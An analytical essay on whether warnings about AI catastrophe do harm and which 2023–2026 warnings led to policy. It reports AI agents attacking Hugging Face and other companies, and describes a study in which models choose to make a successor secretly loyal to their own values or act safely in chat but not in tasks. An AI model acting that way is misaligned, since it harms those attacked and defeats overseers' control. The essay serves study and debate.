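Critics say that alarm about AI has already done harm outside the laboratory, including bad policy, hype, a race between companies, lost credibility, anxiety, violence and even misbehaviour by AI models. These harms may not come from the lack of a remedy, which Forlini complained about, since some could follow from any warning and others only from an exaggerated one.

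### Repeated claims and bad laws

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how this habit can spread a belief through a whole society. Some people know little about the subject and accept the belief because others seem to hold it. Others repeat it or hide their doubts to win approval. Each time someone repeats a belief about a danger, the danger becomes easier to recall and so seems more likely to the next person who hears about it. This process is the availability cascade that Lichtenberg wrote about.

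Suppose a senator hears about Coxon's thread from three colleagues. She may count this as three reasons to believe him, although all three read the same thread. If voters are frightened, she may support a ban she privately thinks is a mistake, and her support then gives other people another reason to believe him. Kuran and Sunstein point out that someone who knows little about a risk has good reason to learn from others, even though false beliefs can spread that way.

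"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" counts the scares over Love Canal, a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, among the costly errors. But cascades of alarm can also draw attention to a neglected problem, and the paper's other examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism. It recommends protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, having experts review proposed rules, and publishing scientific information about risks so that people rely less on what everyone else is saying. It does not call for campaigners to keep quiet.

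In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that exaggerated fear of AI will produce laws that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. But his main example is the fear of unemployment, and he names no law that has had these effects. The state laws on frontier models don't fit his description well, since they mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

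Local opposition to data centres is a better candidate for harm caused by alarm. Lichtenberg cites a count in which opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Whether this was bad policy depends on the project, and fear of extinction was probably not the main cause. In a later poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent of people were worried about higher electricity rates. Opinion had turned against data centres by March, six months before Coxon resigned.

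Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism is plausible, but none of these critics connects a harmful AI law to warnings about extinction. If such a law did pass, the lack of a remedy might be part of the reason. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters became less supportive of banning data centres once they could choose safety standards instead.

### Does talk of doom sell AI?

The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", by which he means publicising frightening predictions about their own products. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious car companies exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same when it published a report about AI that improves itself beyond human control.

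Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might destroy the economy or the human race, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to explain what their products do and justify the cost, as ordinary companies do.

A third possibility is that Amodei believes the danger is real but thinks less careful companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. He may be wrong, and the belief is convenient for him, but someone who holds it can sell AI and warn about it without lying. The comparison with Ford also fails because Ford's customers would be safe from the fires if it stopped selling its trucks, whereas Anthropic's customers could still die because of another company's AI if Anthropic stopped. Newport is right that nobody would let Ford go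 on selling the trucks, but that is a reason for a regulator to step in, and the regulator would need Ford to disclose the fault.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that a warning about AI could work as an advertisement even if it was sincere. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, and he thought most of them were really worried. But he reasoned that a product powerful enough to end humanity must also be powerful enough to transform a business, so "doomsaying is great marketing". A manager who hears the warning may mainly fear being left behind.

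The evidence that warnings about AI help sell it is weak. Neither Calo nor Newport shows that a warning brought in a customer or an investor. Companies accused of selling something deadly have usually denied it, and one of Newport's readers pointed out that oil companies hid what they knew about climate change. Warnings also make the public want regulation, which an advertiser would not normally want, although investors may respond differently. If warnings do help sell AI, exaggeration would make the problem worse, but an accurate account of a very powerful technology would also attract buyers.

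### Did safety fears help start the race?

The evidence that alarm encouraged people to build advanced AI is stronger, because some of the builders have said so. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he and Elon Musk, who had given similar warnings, helped found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company focused on safety. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

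If Altman is right, Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of building superintelligence, helped to create two of the companies now trying to build it. Altman's remark was partly a provocation, and it doesn't show how much later AI would have arrived without Yudkowsky. Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI began, and companies would have had commercial reasons to build AI anyway. But a few well-funded companies can change the pace of a small field, so Yudkowsky's effect may have been large.

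Governments can react in the same way. Calo imagined American policymakers concluding that if AI was so dangerous, the United States had better not let China develop it first. A similar warning had this effect in 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American project that built one.

This harm occurred even though the people raising the alarm proposed practical remedies. OpenAI's founders planned to build the technology themselves, more responsibly, and Einstein's letter recommended faster research. A warning that comes with a proposal can therefore do more damage than one without, if the proposal is to win the race. Forlini's demand for something specific is reasonable, but a specific proposal might not help.

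### Is it crying wolf?

Lewis also accuses people who warn about AI of repeating an old mistake. He lists predicted disasters that never happened, including an age of famine announced in 1964 and the claim in the early 1970s that the Earth couldn't sustain four billion people. The world now has about eight billion. Such failed predictions could matter because, in the studies of tornado warnings, more people died in places with more false alarms.

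Some of Lewis's examples weaken his argument. He mocks a commentator who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, pointing out that Covid-19 killed seven million in three years. The prediction was too high by that count, but the pandemic began within about a year, and anyone who had dismissed the warning as another scare would have been badly prepared. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war, which never happened, was a real threat to humanity, so he agrees that a warning can be right even if the disaster doesn't occur.

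Sometimes people heed a warning and prevent the disaster. In the 1990s many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that the machines would fail when 1999 became 2000. Programmers spent years correcting the fault, and little went wrong on the day. Many people remember this as a false alarm. A successful warning about AI could also leave no visible proof that it was needed.

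Critics also sometimes treat a call for precaution as a failed prediction. Someone who wants companies to test every model above a certain size isn't predicting that the next one will cause a catastrophe, any more than a fire inspector predicts that a particular building will burn down. A dated forecast is a prediction, and people can check it once the date has passed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, estimated in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043. Coxon's warning will seem wrong as early as 2030 if people forget that he said "could".

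So far the public hasn't stopped paying attention to warnings about AI. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or collective statements about AI safety since 2023, and the most recent, Coxon's resignation, reached far more people than the earlier resignations. If repeated warnings had exhausted the public's patience, he should have reached fewer. However, people can pay attention to a warning without trusting it, and the attack on Hugging Face had given them a new reason to listen. The charge of crying wolf is therefore fair against confident predictions with early dates, but weak against warnings that state a modest probability. It would still apply to a false prediction that came with a proposed remedy.

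### Have warnings damaged people's mental health?

Newport says that AI companies' publicity is damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people, but he offers no survey or clinical study. One of his readers wrote about how hard it was to become an adult while companies promised a technological singularity, and about hoping to live long enough to build model trains in retirement. The distress sounds real, but one comment can't show how common it is.

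Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, found in 2026 that most people still think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but that nervousness about it is growing. This nervousness may be about jobs or privacy instead of extinction, and it isn't an illness. In the experiments described earlier, single messages usually changed people's concern only slightly. To test Newport's claim, a study would have to follow people for months, measure something like sleep or clinical anxiety, and compare people who read about extinction with people who read other news about AI. Without that comparison, researchers might attribute distress about losing a job to the warnings.

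Alarm could cause distress even if the warning were entirely true. Most people think a doctor should give a patient bad news even though it upsets him, partly because he can then decide what to do. The distress is probably harder to justify when there is no remedy. In Witte's terms, a reader who can't reduce the danger is left to manage the fear. This harm is plausible, but estimating its size would require better evidence than Newport provides.

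### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he carried out both attacks, that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman, and that he told people at the headquarters he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Newsday reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges.

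Police found a document called "Your Last Warning" on the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. Prosecutors say the document called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. It also discussed "our impending extinction", according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). The FBI cited the document as evidence of motive, according to Reuters' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026).

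His lawyer said in April that he was having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him too harshly. In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Her account and the prosecutors' could both be true. Illness may have led him to treat warnings about extinction as a reason for murder, or it might have led him to violence over something else if he had never read them. A court still has to decide what he did and why.

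Early reports made the motive sound more settled than it was. Associated Press quoted the US attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying the authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism", but in the press release he said they would do so if the evidence showed the man had acted to change public policy or coerce officials.

About two years earlier, the man had joined an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said he had posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to calm the rhetoric.

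Even if a court finds that he acted out of fear of extinction, one case can't show how often warnings lead to violence. The case also happened five months before Coxon's thread. Researchers who study attacks on technology mostly point to other grievances. The Soufan Center (2026) traces opposition to AI, including violent opposition, to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns. Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) describes anti-technology violence as decades old but increasingly visible.

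Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Investigators reportedly found a note there that read "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says the two incidents don't show that a unified movement exists.

AlterNet suggests that technology executives may be radicalising people with their own apocalyptic warnings. This is possible, because a person who is certain that everyone will soon die, and that no lawful action can prevent it, may come to see murder as self-defence. Both beliefs go well beyond anything Hubinger said. Campaigners could try to reduce this risk by stating their uncertainty and offering peaceful ways to act. This may not prevent every attack, since the man accused of the attack had spent two years in a forum whose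 organisers wanted political action.

### Can warnings teach AI to misbehave?

Language models learn from text, some of which is about dangerous AI. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might then behave like the AI systems in that text. If so, people who warn about misaligned AI could help to create it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out, along with villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of their training data. One version's documents described AI systems that misbehaved when the stakes were high, and the other's described systems that behaved well.

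The researchers then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They based one scenario on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI system designs its successor. The model had to choose whether to make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks.

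| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the model choose the misaligned action less often, so what people write about AI seems to affect how models behave. But the filter removed science fiction and ordinary news as well as researchers' warnings, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Adding more stories about misbehaving AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 don't show a strong preference either way.

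The effect of the added stories also changed when the researchers trained all four versions further to be helpful and safe. The version given stories about misbehaving AI then did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour it was supposed to avoid. But other ways of adding such stories left a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The version given stories about well-behaved AI kept its advantage. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text.

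Tice and colleagues used models far smaller than commercial ones, and tested only which answers the models chose to short questions. A stronger model that works as an agent might behave differently. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study at Anthropic in which safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it carried out tasks. It also reports Hubinger's worry that the problem may get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because people write more negatively about superhuman AI than about ordinary assistants.

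This is the only alleged harm whose mechanism researchers have tested in a controlled experiment, and the results support the critics in part. But developers choose their models' training data, and they can counter the effect without asking anyone to stop warning about AI. The best version of the model in the experiment was trained on all the usual alarming text, plus examples of AI behaving well, many of which described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. A version trained on almost no text about AI made more than three times as many misaligned choices as the best version. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, which seems a small loss if the result also holds for larger models.

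### The cost of saying nothing

Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that there are risks on every side of a decision, so any precaution creates hazards of its own. A decision not to warn people about AI can also do harm. If AI developers fear a catastrophe but sound calm in public, legislators will weigh the benefits of AI against a danger that looks smaller than the developers think it is.

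In the clearest recent example of a warning that failed to reach the right people, one team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Better communication with managers might have prevented the attack. But those managers needed specific information, so the example supports detailed warnings more than general alarm.

Trying to silence people carries a further risk. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat after attacks like the one on Altman's home. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* (2026) reports that researchers fear mass surveillance of peaceful protesters and the silencing of reasonable demands for regulation could push more people towards violence. This judgement is based on other kinds of extremism, and nobody has measured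 the effect for AI.

Whether raising alarm is better than staying silent depends on how much risk the alarm removes and how much harm it causes. As a rough example, suppose an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, about what Covid-19 cost, and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The expected damage is $100 billion. A warning that led people to remove one hundredth of that risk would be worth $1 billion, so it would be worth giving even if it also led to a badly written law that did $300 million of harm. If the warning removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth $100 million, which is less than the harm from the law.

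These figures are invented, but they show that a remedy matters mainly because it increases the benefit of a warning. Most of the harms above don't come from the lack of a remedy. If nobody who heard Coxon could reduce the danger, even a little distress or bad policy would outweigh the good he did. But if he persuaded a few people who could reduce it, the harms critics have demonstrated so far are probably too small to show that he should have kept quiet.

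## Did the warnings of 2023 to 2026 lead to action?

Coxon's thread was one of several prominent warnings since 2023. Comparing them is a rough way to find out which kinds lead people who can reduce the danger to act.

| Warning | What it asked for | How far it spread | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 signatures | No leading company paused |
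| One-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a "global priority" | Hundreds of researchers and executives signed | Britain held a summit on AI safety and founded a testing institute that November |
| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, May 2024 | That OpenAI put safety first | 6.1 million views | OpenAI's board set up a safety committee within two weeks |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Over 100,000 signatures | No government adopted a ban |
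| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic, February 2026 | No particular policy | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Little political response |
| AI company employees' letter, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to make slowing AI possible | 1,134 signatures at first, 1,324 within a week | Amodei's plan for a slower pace, six weeks later |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Mainly that researchers "call for different conditions" | 150 million views in two days | Senators and British politicians spoke out within about 48 hours |

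The last column lists what happened next, which may have had other causes.

### Do specific demands work better?

The 2023 pause letter specified who should stop, what they should stop doing and for how long, but no leading company stopped. The statement on extinction, published two months later, proposed no measure, yet Britain held its summit and founded its institute within about six months. These outcomes fit poorly with the view, suggested by Forlini's criticism of Coxon, that a warning achieves more when it makes a specific demand.

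But both warnings came before the summit, as did the release of ChatGPT, which gave governments their own reasons to take an interest in AI. Nobody can say how much each contributed. The pause letter also asked for more than the statement on extinction. A minister loses little by agreeing that a danger deserves priority, but a pause would have delayed competing companies by six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, while most of the pause letter's prominent supporters worked elsewhere. The vaguer warning may have done better because it was easier to accept, or because of who signed it.

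The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", proposed a policy and had powerful supporters. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day the letter appeared, all of them employees of companies building frontier models. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

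The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a neutral party verifying that every company complied.

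Even this demand was only fairly specific, because the letter named no bill, agency, budget or deadline, and Nolan found its language careful and slightly vague. The letter did have influence. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Two months later, the White House accord set no limit on the pace of development.

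The letter may have had more effect inside the companies. Its signatories worked for rival companies, and each could now see that the others shared the worry. Amodei signed it in July and gave his own plan nearly the same title in September.

The comparison therefore supports neither the claim that specific demands get results while vague alarm doesn't, nor the opposite claim. It covers only seven warnings, which differed in timing, authorship and how much they asked for. Views and signatures also aren't comparable measures of reach, since reading a post takes much less commitment than signing a letter that an employer will see.

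### How much of the reaction was a reaction to Coxon?

Lichtenberg describes the political response to Coxon as more immediate and bipartisan than the response to any earlier episode. Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg also mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development and a Labour MP's proposal to ban "out-of-control" models.

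Some of this was under way before Coxon's post. Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had announced their bill five days earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The Labour MP was presumably Alex Sobel, who introduced his bill on 8 September, the day of the post. He used a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a new law, and MPs have to book those slots in advance.

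The main American proposals in the news that month were also older than the thread:

| Proposal | Public since | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | September 2025 | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Frontier Act | July 2026 | Require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September 2026 | Have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely |
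| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September 2026 | Ban superintelligence permanently, and pause advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules |

The Frontier Act came out of earlier work by its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from a broader bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described their draft in early June. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act appeared on the same day as Sanders's announcement.

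Coxon drew more attention to these proposals. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bills. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on theirs. The Democrat Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with a Republican that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. He also suggested to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House in November.

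In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, three days after the post. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The signatories asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement.

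This weakens Forlini's criticism. Coxon offered the public almost nothing to do, but several politicians already had proposals ready, and his post gave them a much larger audience. A warning doesn't have to include a remedy if other people have already written one, but far fewer such proposals existed in May 2024, when Leike resigned.

### What the participants say moved them

Amodei published his plan four days after Coxon's post but doesn't name the post as a reason. He writes that two things convinced him: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

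Altman gave a similar account, calling the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and saying it had forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI had cited the same evidence on 3 September, calling the reports of agents hacking real companies a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

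These accounts aren't conclusive. A chief executive has little reason to credit a former employee who has just accused his company of gambling with people's lives, and a senator who wants a vote will cite a documented break-in before somebody's opinion. But people with very different interests named the same event, and several did so before Coxon resigned. The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

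One of the strongest federal interventions of the year followed a demonstration of what a model could do, rather than a public warning of this kind. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. By the end of July, according to Nolan, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Unlike the later accord, these restrictions were binding.

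### Was it really about data centres?

Lichtenberg's rival explanation is that Americans had already turned against the industry for other reasons. He cites three organisations that tracked opinion on data centres, and all found that it moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Leike resigned long before this change, Sharma during it, and Coxon six months after it. By the time Coxon resigned, at least 71 per cent of people in two polls opposed having a data centre near them, a higher share than opposed nuclear plants. Two governors who had welcomed the industry, the Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had also moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer.

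This explains Coxon's audience better than it explains the bills. Voters angry about their electricity costs might want fewer data centres, and Abbott and Shapiro responded to that. Those voters have no obvious reason to want a federal programme that tests AI models. Opposition to data centres could still have made such a programme safer for politicians to support, because criticising AI companies had become popular.

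The three resignations are not enough to tell the possible causes apart. Opposition to data centres grew from one resignation to the next, but AI models also became much more capable. Coxon also had Hubinger's support, which according to Axios made his warning "vastly more explosive". Chance may have helped too. Lichtenberg notes that a post can spread because a few large accounts happened to share it early, so a nearly identical post might not have spread.

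### What timing can't settle

Trump and the companies signed their accord exactly three weeks after Coxon's post. The timing is weak evidence that the post led to the accord, because there was important news about AI safety almost every week in the summer of 2026. If such events had occurred at random, once every ten days on average, there would have been about an 88 per cent chance of at least one in the three weeks after any date.

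A measure's content is a better clue to its cause. The accord addresses hacking by models, as in the July incidents, but does not limit recursive self-improvement, which Coxon feared most. Basu also describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Amodei's plan does address self-improvement, but Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, and the July letter was also about the danger of self-improvement.

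Coxon's public resignation may still have affected the timing or strength of what followed. Amodei might have published his essay later, or made fewer commitments in it, if Coxon had resigned quietly. Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself, so he may have wanted it because public alarm had made legislation more likely. In that case, Coxon would have helped bring about an accord that made stricter measures less urgent. A historian would need early drafts and dated correspondence from Anthropic and the White House to decide between these possibilities.

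### The attack on "doomerism"

The alarm also produced a backlash against what its opponents call doomerism, meaning exaggerated belief in an AI catastrophe. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" in a written statement, and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his impeachments. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump then phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

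Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated operation connected with the election. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that two days after Trump's posts, Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The proposals already waiting in Congress and Parliament show only that other people were worried before Coxon spoke, though they might make the timing look suspicious. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that by late September Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of doomerism.

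Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would want rules that could bankrupt it. His question implies that the companies were acting against their own interests, which fits badly with his administration's claim that the same companies wanted an antitrust exemption to protect their lead. A simpler answer is that some of these executives believe what they say about the danger.

Lambert had predicted that the episode would give people who want faster development an excuse to dismiss safety work, and Trump's posts fit that prediction. Basu writes that Trump had favoured faster AI development from the start and that what changed was how personally he took the campaign for safety, so the posts don't show that Coxon turned him against regulation. Any harm was in making the subject more partisan. Cruz had called the risk frightening only days before Trump, his party's leader, called it a hoax.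 Trump's posts didn't silence every Republican, since Hawley's push for a vote became public the next day.

A practical proposal would probably not have prevented the backlash. Amodei had published a three-step plan two days before Trump's posts, and Trump's allies attacked him anyway.

### What became of the bills

Congress had passed none of the bills in the table by early December. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after the November election. On 23 September, Sanders and Casar released the details of their bill, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News'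 *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the election may still affect AI policy, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lieu could then get his committee. But bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can still veto it.

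In Britain the government opposed Sobel's bill as the wrong approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law without government support. Burnham did more about the lawmakers' other request. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four aims: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. These measures do not include a ban, and no other country has yet signed the compact.

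Burnham cited recent events as his reasons. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. He also published a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). The institute added that clear evidence of self-improving AI might arrive only after self-improvement had begun.

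Britain had founded that institute in November 2023, six months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. If the statement helped bring this about, some of its effect took three years to appear, so in December 2026 it is too early to say what Coxon's warning will achieve.
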